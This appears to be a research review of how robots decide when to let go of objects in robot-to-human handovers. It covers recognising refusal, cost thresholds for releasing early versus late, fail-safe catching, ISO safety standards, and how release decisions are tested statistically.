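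A robot also has reason to wait when a person pauses mid-movement. Thoduka and colleagues mention an earlier robot that can adapt when someone stops partway through reaching and then continues. If a robot treated every hesitation as a refusal, it would withdraw a glass from someone who had only paused to finish a sentence. But waiting, however long, doesn't show whether the person is refusing or hasn't noticed the offer.

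A robot can find out by asking. The question "Would you like this water now, later or not at all?" makes refusing as easy as accepting, and lets the person say "not yet" rather than "no".

Sarathy and colleagues note that nobody wants a care robot to ask for approval of every movement. Some questions are also tactless. In their example, a cleaner in a hospital room clears away empty food containers and throws out some of the patient's greeting cards. Even asking whether to throw out the cards might be inappropriate, because it suggests the cleaner thinks they are rubbish. A robot should leave such things alone unless someone asks it to take them.

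When a person clearly refuses an object, the robot should withdraw it. This shows that the robot has understood and frees the space in front of the person. If the person is already touching the object, a sudden retreat could spill it or look like snatching, so the robot should announce the movement and go slowly. Afterwards it should explain itself, for example by saying "I'll take it back to the kitchen, just call if you want it." Thoduka and colleagues cite research in which people wanted a robot to explain why a handover had failed and found non-verbal signals insufficient.

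Setting the object down lets the person decide whether to take it. This works well for someone who is busy, undecided or unable to hold the object in mid-air, and the robot no longer has to choose when to let go. It needs a clear, stable surface within the person's reach. It is a poor choice for hot soup near a child or a glass next to somebody's elbow, and a person who has said "no" may not want the object left beside them.

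A robot offering a glass of water should wait briefly, ask once, and put the glass on the side table if it gets no answer. If the person is holding the glass without pulling, the robot should keep its own grip while it asks.

### Should silence ever trigger release?

Arguably, a robot should never treat a person's silence as a reason to let go. People stay silent for too many different reasons. For example, the people playing on their phones never noticed the robot, and the taxi passenger kept her distress to herself. The robot can usually ask easily instead.

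The argument is sound if the person does nothing else, but then the robot has no reason to let go anyway, because the person isn't holding the object and it would fall.

Silence alone doesn't show that a person refuses an object. A mechanic who holds out a hand, closes it round the wrench and pulls firmly has accepted it without a word, and the robot should let go because of the pull. A rule that also required a spoken "yes" would annoy the mechanic and exclude people who can't speak.

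The hard case is again the person who holds the glass without pulling, and who now doesn't answer when the robot asks. Their silence could mean that they are waiting, thinking or unable to hear the question. A robot that let go after ten seconds of steady holding would still not know whether they wanted to take the glass.

If a robot explains its rule beforehand, as suggested earlier for pulling, it could treat holding on as an answer. But it would need some sign that the person had understood, such as a nod. Without one, it should ask them to let go and then set the glass down.

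A robot should never release an object just because the person is silent, but it shouldn't withhold the object for that reason either when the person's actions are clear. The same applies when the robot takes things away. If a diner says nothing as the robot reaches for their plate, the robot shouldn't treat the silence as agreement.

### Refusals in care

A missed refusal matters more in care, where the object may be a medicine and the person may be unable to leave. Thoduka and colleagues chose their failures with healthcare in mind. They note that patients may have cognitive or physical impairments, and the failures were part of a competition for healthcare robots that had to fetch objects. Their objects include a pill box and a bottle of eye drops. But students acting out a refusal can't show how a patient with dementia turns down a pill box, or how often a robot would misread that refusal.

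A person with dementia may not reach for a cup because they don't recognise it, don't understand the question or don't want a drink. The robot could ask again in simpler words and show them the cup, but repeating the question over and over would pressure them. If the person pushes the cup away, the robot should treat that as a refusal for now, even if they said "yes", because they may have said it to be agreeable. It should try again later if the person needs to drink.

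With medicine, the robot has fewer safe options. Someone else could take pills left on a table, or the patient could take them later along with the next dose. If a patient turns the pills away or doesn't respond, the robot should keep hold of them, move back and call a nurse. The nurse can find out whether the patient is refusing, has trouble swallowing or wants to finish breakfast first.

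## How should the robot weigh letting go too early against holding on too long?

A robot that holds out an object can rarely be certain that the person wants it and has a firm grasp. How sure it needs to be before letting go depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which varies a lot between objects. Releasing a cup of hot tea too early could scald someone, so the robot should wait until it is nearly certain. It can release a paper napkin on a good guess, because dropping a napkin does little harm and waiting longer would make the person tug at it.

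### What each mistake does to the person

| Object | The robot lets go too early | The robot holds on too long |
|---|---|---|
| Mug of hot tea | The tea scalds the person's lap or hand | The person tugs and the tea slops over the rim |
| Kitchen knife | The knife falls on a foot or turns in a loose hand | The person pulls harder, and their hand may slip onto the blade |
| Heavy box | The box lands on a foot or drags the person's arms down | The person strains their back, or stumbles when the grip finally opens |
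| Empty paper cup | The cup lands on the floor | The person crushes the cup or gives up |

The way the robot presents an object changes these harms. Ortenzi and colleagues recommend pointing the tip of a knife away from the person and offering the handle of a cup of hot coffee. They also note that a robot may struggle to judge how dangerous an unfamiliar object is. It could treat everything it doesn't recognise as hazardous, but this would slow handovers.

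Late release can injure people because they respond to a stuck object by pulling harder. Suppose someone pulls a 5 kg box towards themselves with 40 N and the gripper suddenly opens. Nothing now opposes the pull, so the box accelerates at 40 ÷ 5 = 8 metres per second squared. If the person takes 0.2 seconds to react, the box travels 16 cm and reaches 1.6 metres per second while they are still leaning backwards. A fit warehouse worker would probably take a step back, but a frail person could fall.

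Pallomo (2019), in *A Framework for Robotic Grasping and Handover With an Underactuated Three-Fingered Hand*, describes the same build-up on a smaller scale. The robot's hand opened only after three force readings in a row exceeded 0.5 N. Because it didn't open at the first pull, the user pulled harder, and the force rose far above 0.5 N before the object jerked free. Heavier objects made the jerk worse. Pallomo compared this controller to "trying to remove something that got stuck somewhere". A second controller, which loosened the fingers gradually, roughly halved the peak force for a pull straight out of the hand.

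### A rule for when to let go

A simple calculation shows how the two harms should affect the robot's decision. Let p be the probability that the person has a firm grasp and wants the object. Letting go is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and holding on is a mistake with probability p. The expected costs are

cost of letting go = (1 − p) × early-release harm,

cost of holding on = p × late-release harm.

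Letting go is better when the first cost is lower than the second, which happens when

p > early-release harm / (early-release harm + late-release harm).

Only the ratio of the harms matters, so a designer doesn't need to measure them in any particular unit. The ratios in this table are illustrative and weren't measured.

| | Hot tea | Empty paper cup |
|---|---|---|
| Early-release harm to late-release harm | 99 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
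| Let go if p is above | 99/100 = 0.99 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Cost of letting go when p is 0.9 | 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Cost of holding on when p is 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Better choice when p is 0.9 | Hold on | Let go |

Given the same evidence, the robot should let go of the paper cup but keep holding the tea. A robot that uses the same threshold for every object, whether 1 N or 3 N, doesn't make this distinction.

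The evidence can include what happened before the person touched the object. If p starts at 0.5, the robot needs force readings that are 99 times more likely when someone is really taking the tea than when they aren't. If the person asked for the tea and is looking at it, p might start at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Readings only 11 times more likely would then be enough, because 9 × 11 = 99. A robot that already has evidence that the person wants the tea can therefore let go sooner without taking a bigger risk.

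A threshold of 0.99 is still very hard to meet, since even Li and colleagues' probing robot succeeded in only 97.5% of handovers. A designer might use a lidded cup, which reduces the harm of an early release and so lowers the threshold.

The harm of a late release also depends on the person. Someone who relies on the robot for every drink, and has to struggle for each one, suffers more than an office worker who can walk to the kitchen. If the harm of holding on to the tea is 10 for the person who relies on the robot, instead of 1, the threshold falls to 99/109, or about 0.91. A designer who considers only spills will set the threshold too high for the people who need the robot most, and they will find it frustrating to use.

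The rule also combines two kinds of early release that can do very different amounts of harm. If the person has no firm grasp, the tea spills. If they have a firm grasp but don't want the tea, they are left holding a mug. Suppose these harms are 99 and 5, with probabilities of 0.5% and 5%, and the harm of holding on too long is 1. The person is then taking the tea with a probability of 94.5%, and the costs are

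letting go: 0.005 × 99 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.745,

holding on: 0.945 × 1 = 0.945.

Letting go is slightly better, although 94.5% is below the simple rule's 99% threshold. For medicine, the order of the harms may be reversed. A dropped pill is a nuisance, but a confused patient might swallow a pill they were holding only because the robot pressed it on them.

### When waiting, asking or setting the object down is better

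The rule gives the robot only two options and treats the decision as final, but a robot that holds on can decide again a fraction of a second later, with more evidence. Waiting helps most near the threshold. When p is exactly 0.99 for the tea, letting go and holding on both have an expected loss of 0.99. If another half-second of force readings would settle the question, and the delay adds a loss of only 0.1 for the person, waiting is much better than committing to either.

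A delay in letting go does more harm the longer it lasts. People hardly notice half a second, but after several seconds they start to tug, and the eventual release also becomes more harmful. If someone has been pulling hard, the robot should therefore loosen its grip gradually, even if it has just become confident that they want the object.

Asking can be compared with the other options in the same way. Suppose the annoyance of being asked counts as 0.2 on the same scale, and the answer removes all doubt. For the paper cup, asking is best if p is between 0.2 and 0.95. Below that range the robot can hold on, and above it the robot can let go, because the risk of a mistake is too small to justify the interruption. For the tea, asking is worthwhile up to a p of about 0.998. The robot would still have to check the person's grasp before letting go.

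Setting the tea on a table nearly eliminates the risk of a bad release and delays the person by only a few seconds. For someone with a tremor, it may be the best option even if they clearly want the mug.

### What people do when a robot waits for a pull

Some robots use a timer to limit the harm of holding on too long. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna and colleagues observed 68 people using such a robot. The participants had never handled objects with the robot and knew little about what it could do. They worked with it to fill a shelf over four rounds of four objects, and the researchers had programmed it to fail at certain steps. After some of these failures, the robot held out the object and said, "Can you please take the object back?" It opened its gripper when the person pulled with at least 3 N, or ten seconds after the request if they had not pulled that hard.

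The researchers sorted people's behaviour into three patterns. Some people pulled the object out within three seconds of touching it. Others took longer, pulling weakly at first and then harder when they noticed the gripper was still closed. In the third pattern, people held the object with little or no pull until the timer opened the gripper. Some of them told the robot to let go, but it could not respond to speech at that point. Some participants used both hands, which the researchers interpreted as extra caution.

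| Largest change in a person's behaviour | Participants |
|---|---|
| Between pulling and holding without a pull | 27 |
| Between pulling promptly and pulling slowly | 17 |
| Only between one hand and two | 4 |
| No change | 20 |

So 48 of the 68 changed how they took objects within a single session. The counts combine changes in both directions, so they don't show whether people learned to pull. The 27 would include someone who pulled at first and later waited for the timer, as well as someone who did the opposite. Some people may even have learned to wait, since waiting worked. The robot also explained its failures in more detail in some rounds than in others, which could have affected how people behaved.

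The study shows that a robot can't classify a person once and rely on the result. Someone who tugged at the first object may hold the next one patiently, and a robot that lets go only when it feels a tug will keep them waiting. Khanna and colleagues recommend that robots adapt during the interaction and use speech as well as force.

The timer worked safely because the gripper had a large base that supported the object after the fingers opened, and the person could lift the object out whenever they liked. Letting go too early did almost no harm, so the probability the robot needed before letting go was also close to zero.

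The same timer would be dangerous with an ordinary two-fingered gripper, because it started when the robot made its request and ran whether or not anyone had touched the object. If the person was still putting down their phone after ten seconds, a glass would fall to the floor. If they first touched the glass after nine seconds, they would have one second to grasp it firmly. It would be safer for the robot to ask a question or set the glass down when the time ran out.

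### Catching an object after a wrong release

A robot can reduce the harm of an early release by catching the object. In *A fail-safe object handover controller* (2016), Parastegari and colleagues built a controller that monitors the object's acceleration after the gripper starts to open, and closes the gripper again if the acceleration indicates a fall. *Failure Recovery in Robot-Human Object Handover* (2018) describes a version on a two-armed Baxter robot, which uses a motion sensor on the gripper to detect whether the object is dropping and a force sensor at the gripper's base to respond to the person's pull.

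Pallomo's thesis, which adapts this earlier work to a three-fingered hand, explains how detection can work with cheap parts. An optical sensor from a computer mouse, fixed to the robot's palm, measures how far the object's surface has moved between readings. It records 400 counts per inch, and the software reads it 100 times a second. Since an inch is 0.0254 metres,

acceleration = change in counts between readings × (0.0254 / 400) × 100²,

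which is 0.635 metres per second squared for each count. The robot closes its hand above 3.8 metres per second squared, or a change of about six counts. Pallomo chose this value because objects in handovers between people had not accelerated at more than about 4, while a freely falling object accelerates at 9.8.

A robot that lets go too early has to close its hand quickly to catch the object. An object falls about 5 cm in the first 0.1 seconds and 20 cm in the first 0.2 seconds. If a glass extends 8 cm above the robot's fingers, its rim passes them after 0.13 seconds. The robot has to detect the fall, send the command and close its fingers within that time. It has longer with a tall bottle and almost no time with a toothbrush held by its top end.

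The mouse sensor also has to be within a few millimetres of the object and works badly on curved or plain surfaces, so it is poorly suited to a smooth drinking glass. The robot could also mistake a quick snatch for a fall, since the object may accelerate as much in both cases, and close its fingers on the person's hand. The gripper should therefore close gently, and only if the object is moving down.

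A reliable catch would let the robot release objects on weaker evidence. Suppose that dropping a jar is 99 times as bad as holding on to it too long, and that the robot catches nine out of ten falling jars without damage. The average harm from letting go too early then falls from 99 to 9.9 times the harm from holding on too long, and the threshold for letting go falls from 0.99 to 9.9/10.9, or about 0.91. The benefit is smaller for an open mug of tea, because the tea would spill even if the robot caught the mug.

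If the catch fails, the robot has to deal with the person's reaction. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) recorded how 41 people in a laboratory and a hospital reacted when a robot failed to help them find medical items. The robot was a crash cart (a trolley that holds medicines and equipment for emergencies) that guided people to items with sounds and lights. A hidden operator made it fail in its speech, timing, understanding of requests and search for items.

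In the 214 recorded interactions, people felt worse and less in control after failures than after successes. As failures repeated, they became less confused and more frustrated. When asked how the robot should recover, they strongly preferred speech to lights or other non-verbal signals. These were communication failures, and the cart dropped nothing on anyone, so the results may not fully apply to a spilled drink. Still, they suggest that a robot that has let go too early should say so and explain what it will do next. A second identical mistake would probably annoy the person more than the first, so after one failed release the robot could offer to put the object on a table.

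### A child pulling at a knife

Suppose a robot is carrying a kitchen knife to a cook when a four-year-old grabs the handle and pulls. The child has a firm grasp and obviously wants the knife, so p is close to 1 and the cost rule would have the robot let go. The rule fails because it doesn't account for the harm that giving someone an object they want can do. A robot therefore needs a separate check on whether this person should have the object, and pulling should never override that check.

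Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, discuss a similar check for spoken commands. Before a robot accepts a command, it should consider five things:

- whether it knows how to carry out the command;
- whether it is physically able to;
- whether it can do so now, given its other goals;
- whether its role obliges it to do this for this person;
- whether the action would break a moral or social norm.

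A pull on an object is a request without words, so the conditions that apply to spoken requests are useful here too. For example, a robot may know how to release a knife and be able to, but handing it to a small child would break an obvious norm.

Briggs and colleagues also cite evidence that when a robot asks someone to clarify an unacceptable request, it can make the speaker and any bystanders think the request might be acceptable. So the robot can ask "Would you like this?" when it is holding tea, but it should refuse the child clearly by saying, "No, I can't give you the knife." Holding on silently would be worse, because the child might think the gripper was stuck and pull harder.

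In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, a small humanoid robot protested when people told it to knock over a tower of cans it had just built, but gave in after the third repeated request. A robot holding a knife must not give in like this when a child pulls on it, since the child would learn that pulling for long enough works. The robot also can't rely on speech alone, because a four-year-old may ignore what it says.

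Resisting the pull is dangerous too. The child may lean back with their full weight and fall if their fingers slip off the handle. If they have grabbed the blade, a rigid arm would hold the knife still while their hand slid along the edge. Keeping the gripper closed but letting the arm yield seems safer, because the knife then moves with the hand and the child has less to pull against. The robot should also call an adult and avoid snatching the knife back. This advice is based on reasoning about the forces, because researchers can hardly test it with real knives and children.

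It is much better to avoid the struggle. A robot can carry knives in a closed container, keep its arm folded when a child is within reach, and put the knife on a high counter for the cook. Presenting the handle, as is usually advised, helps an adult take the knife but also makes it easier for a child to grab. The robot may also mistake a short adult for a child and refuse to give a cook the knife, so adults should have an easy way to correct it.

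### What safety standards say about dropped loads and power loss

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate safety standards for industrial and service robots. The industrial standard, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in 2025. An annex to part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) lists which clauses address the EU Machinery Directive's requirements on falling objects and power supply failures. The new edition also requires a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, says the robot should make such a stop "without unintentionally releasing the load".

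Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) would not apply to a robot that serves drinks at home, because it excludes uses where the public, children or non-working adults have access. It also excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

The current safety standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the final draft of its replacement. Manufacturers are already preparing for it, and the testing company Intertek calls the new edition EN ISO 13482:2026 in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has sections on power failure, robots that become unstable while carrying loads, and physical contact with people. It excludes robots that count as medical devices, so a robot that brings pills may need to meet different requirements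 from one that brings water.

If power fails during a handover, a rule against dropping loads can't fully settle what the gripper should do. A gripper that opens would drop a mug of tea, but one that stays closed may trap a finger or leave someone pulling at a robot that can't respond. For most objects, the better design is a gripper that stays closed without power and has a release that a person can work by hand. The arm also needs brakes so that it doesn't sag and tip the mug.

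These provisions mainly concern machines that stop or lose power. A robot that mistakes a bump for a pull and opens its gripper is still running, and its hardware is working as designed. Such mistakes would naturally belong in the 2024 draft's section on autonomous decisions and actions, but none of the headings in the draft's general requirements mentions handovers or letting go of an object. The draft also defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, without requiring that the person being touched agree to it.

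ISO is also working on requirements common to both kinds of robot. Its April 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, recognises that people of any age or ability may use service robots. Research has been slow to take up existing standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with much less work on standards.

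Real injuries would be the best guide to how large the harms in the cost rule should be, but the handover literature contains little evidence of them. The safety section of the survey by Ortenzi and colleagues discusses knives and hot coffee but cites no one whom a robot had cut or scalded. Yamada and colleagues counted leaflets dropped in a shopping mall, but those failures were harmless. Batra and colleagues reproduced failures seen during three years of observing crash-cart robots, but these were failures of communication. Few robots have handed hot drinks or knives to the public, so the shortage of recorded injuries is weak evidence of how safe such handovers would be. Until better records exist, designers will have to estimate the harms from similar accidents between people, such as scalds from spilled drinks in hospitals and care homes.

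## How are release decisions tested?

Researchers usually have people take objects from a robot in a laboratory to estimate how often it lets go at the wrong moment. The estimate depends on what they count as a success, what they tell participants to do and how many handovers they run.

### What researchers measure

The most popular measure is the success rate, the share of attempted handovers that succeed. Ortenzi and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why handovers fail, and that differences between experiments make the rates hard to compare. Even the definition of failure varies. Li and colleagues counted a handover as a failure if the person didn't have a firm grasp when the gripper opened. *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) counted software and communication faults as well as drops and failures to let go. In *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers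 with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), the robot held a soft toy so loosely that people could take it whenever they liked, so the robot didn't have to decide when to let go.

A robot can do well on most of these measures and still be bad at deciding when to let go.

| Measure | What it records | A bad robot that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of handovers that end as intended | One that opens at any touch, if everyone grasps quickly |
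| Drops | Objects that fall | One that almost never lets go |
| Release delay | Time from the start of the pull until the gripper opens | One that opens at any touch |
| Peak pull | The hardest pull before release | One that opens at any touch |
| Workload | How demanding people found the task | One that drops things when drops don't matter |
| Perceived safety | How safe people felt | One that moves gently but would let go if bumped |

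Li and colleagues tested a robot that used a force rule to decide when to let go. It had the best workload score, although it often let go too early.

Average release delay also leaves out the worst cases, because there is no delay to record if the robot never lets go. Marra and colleagues therefore counted failures as well. A pull was a failure if it did not lead to a release within 2.8 seconds, and the count included the real pulls that ended the trials in which the robot first had to hold on.

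A success rate also doesn't show how long people waited. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, some handovers ended only when the timer opened the gripper, and all of these would count as successes.

### Test designs and the mistakes they reveal

A sighted person can make up for a bad release by grabbing the object as the gripper opens, so the success rate partly measures the person's reflexes. Li and colleagues used blindfolds, which prevent this but cause more accidental touches.

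In one study, expert judges didn't know which method the robot was using, so a researcher's hopes for a new method couldn't influence the scores. A lucky catch after the release didn't count as a success. Scheidemann and colleagues also hid the method from whoever graded how much people had to adjust an object before using it. Their method produced 2.67 times as many handovers with no adjustment as the older one. Participants' ratings of how well the robot's grasp suited the task did not differ significantly between the two methods, so a questionnaire alone could have missed the improvement.

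If everyone in an experiment grasps the object promptly, the results won't reveal whether a robot lets go at any contact. Hold-expected trials, in which the robot should keep holding, expose this fault. Half of the trials in the experiment by Marra and colleagues were of this kind, so a robot that always let go at the first touch would have scored 50%, as would one that never let go. Their version without touch scored only 54%. Researchers should report the two kinds of trial separately, because a single average doesn't show which mistake a robot makes.

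Some situations are too dangerous or too rare to stage with people. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) used simulated people whose behaviour followed from programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. In a manufacturing task and a home care scenario, they exposed more violations of the robot's requirements than a conventional method of generating tests did. Simulated people can repeatedly grab a knife by the blade or change their minds without anyone getting hurt, but they can refuse an object only in ways that a programmer has thought of.

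### R2HandoverSim

Zhang and colleagues built the simulated test R2HandoverSim because researchers had been evaluating handover methods with different objects, robots and questionnaires. It uses 16 household objects in two groups. A robot can hold out the first group, such as bowls and game controllers, in many ways. The second group, such as screwdrivers and drills, has a part that the person needs to grasp. Each method chooses how a robot arm should hold the object and where it should present it to a motionless model of a hand. A trial succeeds if it meets five criteria:

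- **Planning:** the arm can reach the chosen position without a collision.
- **Reach:** part of the object ends up in a set region in front of the palm.
- **Stability:** the object fits between the gripper's fingers, which open to 85 mm.
- **Affordance:** the fingers leave the part that the person needs free. This applies only to the second group.
- **Safety:** the robot doesn't touch the hand.

The researchers compared four methods. FC-Handover predicts how a person's hand will receive the object and grips the opposite side. Handover-VA divides the object into functional parts and uses a fixed rule to turn the handle towards the person. Contact-Handover predicts where people will touch the object and avoids those places. Intent-Handover generates a likely hand pose from a written instruction.

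The researchers then tried all four methods on a real robot with 30 people. Each person took five objects with each method, for 150 handovers per method. The ratings in the table are averages out of 5.

| | FC-Handover | Handover-VA | Contact-Handover | Intent-Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 59.6% | 51.9% | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Simulated trials that failed on safety | 6.6% | 10.2% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
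| Success with people | 63.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Comfort | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Perceived safety | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Naturalness | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Intent-Handover ranked first both in simulation and with people. The method that ranked second in simulation came last with people, so the simulation did not predict the rest of the order well. Intent-Handover's lead is also somewhat uncertain. If all the handovers were independent, two equally good methods would differ by ten points or more about 6% of the time by chance.

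Three of the methods did better with people than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was partly because people turned their wrists to suit the robot. Contact-Handover did worse with people. Noise in the real sensors led the robot to grip the part that people wanted to hold, and some objects slipped. People rated Contact-Handover the least safe method, although it had touched the simulated hand least often.

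Zhang and colleagues conclude that detailed criteria such as affordance predict people's ratings better than overall success does, but their results give this little support. FC-Handover failed the affordance criterion most often, in 9.2% of trials with the second group of objects, yet it came second in all three ratings.

R2HandoverSim doesn't test release, because the software fixes an object rigidly to the gripper once it passes the stability check. A robot could therefore get a perfect score even if it would drop every object or never let go in a real handover. The trials with people did involve letting go, but their success rates don't distinguish failures caused by releasing too early or too late from those caused by presenting the object badly. Zhang and colleagues plan to add moving hands, which a test of release would need.

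### Checking a release rule in Bristol

Webster, Western and colleagues tested the release decision in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016). Their humanoid robot, BERT 2, handed over parts for building a table. It was supposed to let go only if its sensors reported, within a time limit, that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling it. The most important requirement for safety was "If the human is not ready, the robot shall not hand over the object." Another requirement was to hand it over if the person was ready. The researchers also wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

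The researchers checked whether the system met these requirements in three ways. The first was formal verification, which means proving mathematically whether a simplified model of the system meets a requirement. A program called PRISM calculated the probability of success across every sequence of events that the model allowed. The second was a physical simulation that ran the robot's real control software. The third was an experiment in which ten people, most of them roboticists, each took the object ten times after some practice.

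| Test | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Experiment with people, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

The researchers used the disagreements to find errors in their models. The first formal model assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time and that the robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so a missed reading hardly mattered. The next one would probably be right. With real people, the pressure sensor failed mainly when someone pulled gently, and a person who pulls gently is likely to keep pulling gently. In the first simulation, by contrast, the robot dropped the object far too often because some of the physical properties were placeholders.

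The corrected formal model amounted to multiplying four probabilities: that the robot detected the pull, that it located the hand, that its grip held and that its software kept running.

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The three results near 88% are not independent measurements, so their close agreement is less impressive than it looks. The first three numbers came from the experiment with people, and the researchers had also adjusted the simulation to match that experiment. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment alone would have given a similar figure, but argue that the agreement makes the figure more trustworthy.

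More usefully, the simulations revealed a fault that the experiment had missed. In one of the 500 corrected simulations, the robot's control software crashed because it couldn't reach its motion planner in time. If this happens once in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in an experiment with 100 handovers.

The experiment and the simulation barely tested the requirement that the robot not release the object to someone who isn't ready. Participants in the experiment were ready in all 100 handovers, so the robot could not violate the requirement. The simulated person was also ready in all 500 runs. The simulation still recorded 53 cases in which the robot correctly held on, because its checking software defined "ready" by what the sensors reported, and in those cases a sensor had missed the pull or the hand.

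The formal model gave a 100% probability that the robot would meet the requirement. But the researchers had set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero because the experiment had produced none, and it could not have produced any because the participants were always ready. The proof therefore shows that the release rule is sound if false "ready" readings never occur, but not how often they occur.

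### How much can 120 handovers show?

The probing robot that Li and colleagues built succeeded in 117 of 120 handovers, or 97.5%. Another 120 handovers would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that are consistent with the result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on robot training, gives the formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

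where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. With p at 0.975 and n at 120, the interval runs from about 93% to 99%. The robot might let go wrongly once in 14 handovers or less than once in 100.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but these 120 came from only 12 people, and one person with an unusual way of taking things can cause several failures. In the Bristol experiment, one person had 4 of the 12 failures and another had 3, and the variance in people's scores was almost twice what chance would produce. If the participants in the probing trial differed as much, their 120 handovers would give about as much information as 65 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 90% to 99%.

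*LEAF* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, runs 120 trials per model, three for each of 40 tasks. When it compares models, it groups the trials by task instead of treating them as independent. Handover researchers could similarly group their trials by person.

The number of objects matters too. For claims about objects that a robot hasn't handled before, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects, not trials. Li and colleagues used 30 objects. Even if a robot handled all 30 perfectly, its true success rate on similar objects could be as low as 89%. Most of the experiments that Ortenzi and colleagues surveyed used only one type of object, often a bottle.

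Results from smaller groups of trials are even less certain. The full system by Marra and colleagues had a perfect score on seven of its ten types of trial, but it had only ten trials of each type, so each perfect score is consistent with a true success rate of 72%. Comparing two robots is even harder. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), researchers need about 356 independent trials per robot to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

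Showing that a robot rarely fails takes the most trials of all. Suppose a designer wants to be 95% confident that a robot makes fewer than one wrong release in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n handovers without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The robot therefore needs about 3,000 handovers without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 4,700 in total. In *Optometrist's Algorithm*, two handovers took about 50 seconds, so 3,000 would take about 21 hours without a break. A company could feasibly run that many, though it is far more than in any experiment described here. The requirement is also reasonable, because a robot that serves ten drinks a day reaches 1,000 handovers in just over three months.

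Researchers may need fewer trials to compare two robots if they score each trial on a continuous scale instead of yes or no. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which it took 80 yes-or-no trials to establish a difference, but 18 with a continuous score. For handovers, the score could be how far the object sinks in the person's hand after the release.

### Why willing receivers can't test refusal

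No number of trials can show how well a robot recognises refusal if everyone wants the object. A robot's overall accuracy is

(share of willing people × accuracy with them) + (share of unwilling people × accuracy with them).

If everyone in the test is willing to take the object, the second term is zero regardless of how the robot would respond to an unwilling person. A robot that always recognizes refusal would therefore get the same score as one that ignores it, no matter how many handovers are tested.

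Asking participants to act unwilling only partly fills the gap, as with the staged failures that Thoduka and colleagues recorded. Abbate, Giusti and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *Self-Supervised Prediction of the Intention to Interact with a Service Robot* that acted behaviour is easier to read. They trained software on the movements of one person who either took a chocolate from a robot or did not. They then tested it on 12 people who walked towards a different robot and either touched it or pretended to be unwilling to interact or short of time. The software distinguished those who touched the robot from those who were pretending almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

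The same approach worked less well on about 3,400 recordings of people near an office coffee machine, who did not know what the recordings were for. It performed worst at close range, where people stood around chatting without wanting coffee. Handovers also happen at close range, so a robot could easily do worse with real refusals than with acted ones.

Many people refuse a robot's offer in public places. In the field experiment in *Too good to be true*, 388 people noticed the robot and ignored it, compared with 17 who ignored a human giver. The researchers excluded people who wore headphones or never looked, because they might not have heard the offer. But people who walk past a robot aren't touching the object, so their refusals don't test whether the robot would recognise one during the physical transfer.

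### A proposed test with private choices

Researchers could test whether a robot recognizes consent by letting participants make a real choice that the robot can't see. None of the handover experiments described so far did this, so the following design is a proposal.

The participant sits in an armchair with a magazine and a side table. Before each trial, a tablet shows what the robot is about to bring or collect, and the participant chooses to take it, refuse it or keep it. This choice is hidden from the robot, its operator and the people who later judge the videos. Nobody tells participants how to show their choice, and they can change their choice at any time with a foot switch, which leaves their hands free. The objects should include drinks and snacks that some people like and others don't, and participants should be allowed to eat or drink what they take.

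| Private choice | Right outcome | Worst mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Take | The robot lets go once the person has a firm grasp | It drops the object or never lets go |
| Refuse | The robot keeps hold of the object and withdraws it | The person ends up holding something they didn't want |
| Keep | The robot leaves the object with the person | It pulls the object out of their hand |

Researchers should report the results for each choice separately. If people want 90 of 100 objects, a robot that presses all 100 into their hands is right 90% of the time but overrides all 10 refusals. Researchers should also count the robot's questions, since a robot that asked before every movement would make few mistakes but annoy people.

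Many refusals would be easy for the robot to handle, because a robot that waits for a firm grasp will keep a cup that nobody touches. The test therefore needs to give people who don't want the cup a reason to touch it. The robot could hold a lidded cup between the participant and the magazine, or bring it close enough that some people steady it. If someone who chose to refuse then takes the cup without using the foot switch, the robot has made a mistake, even if the person pulled on the cup. An interview afterwards could establish whether they forgot the switch or felt they had to take the cup.

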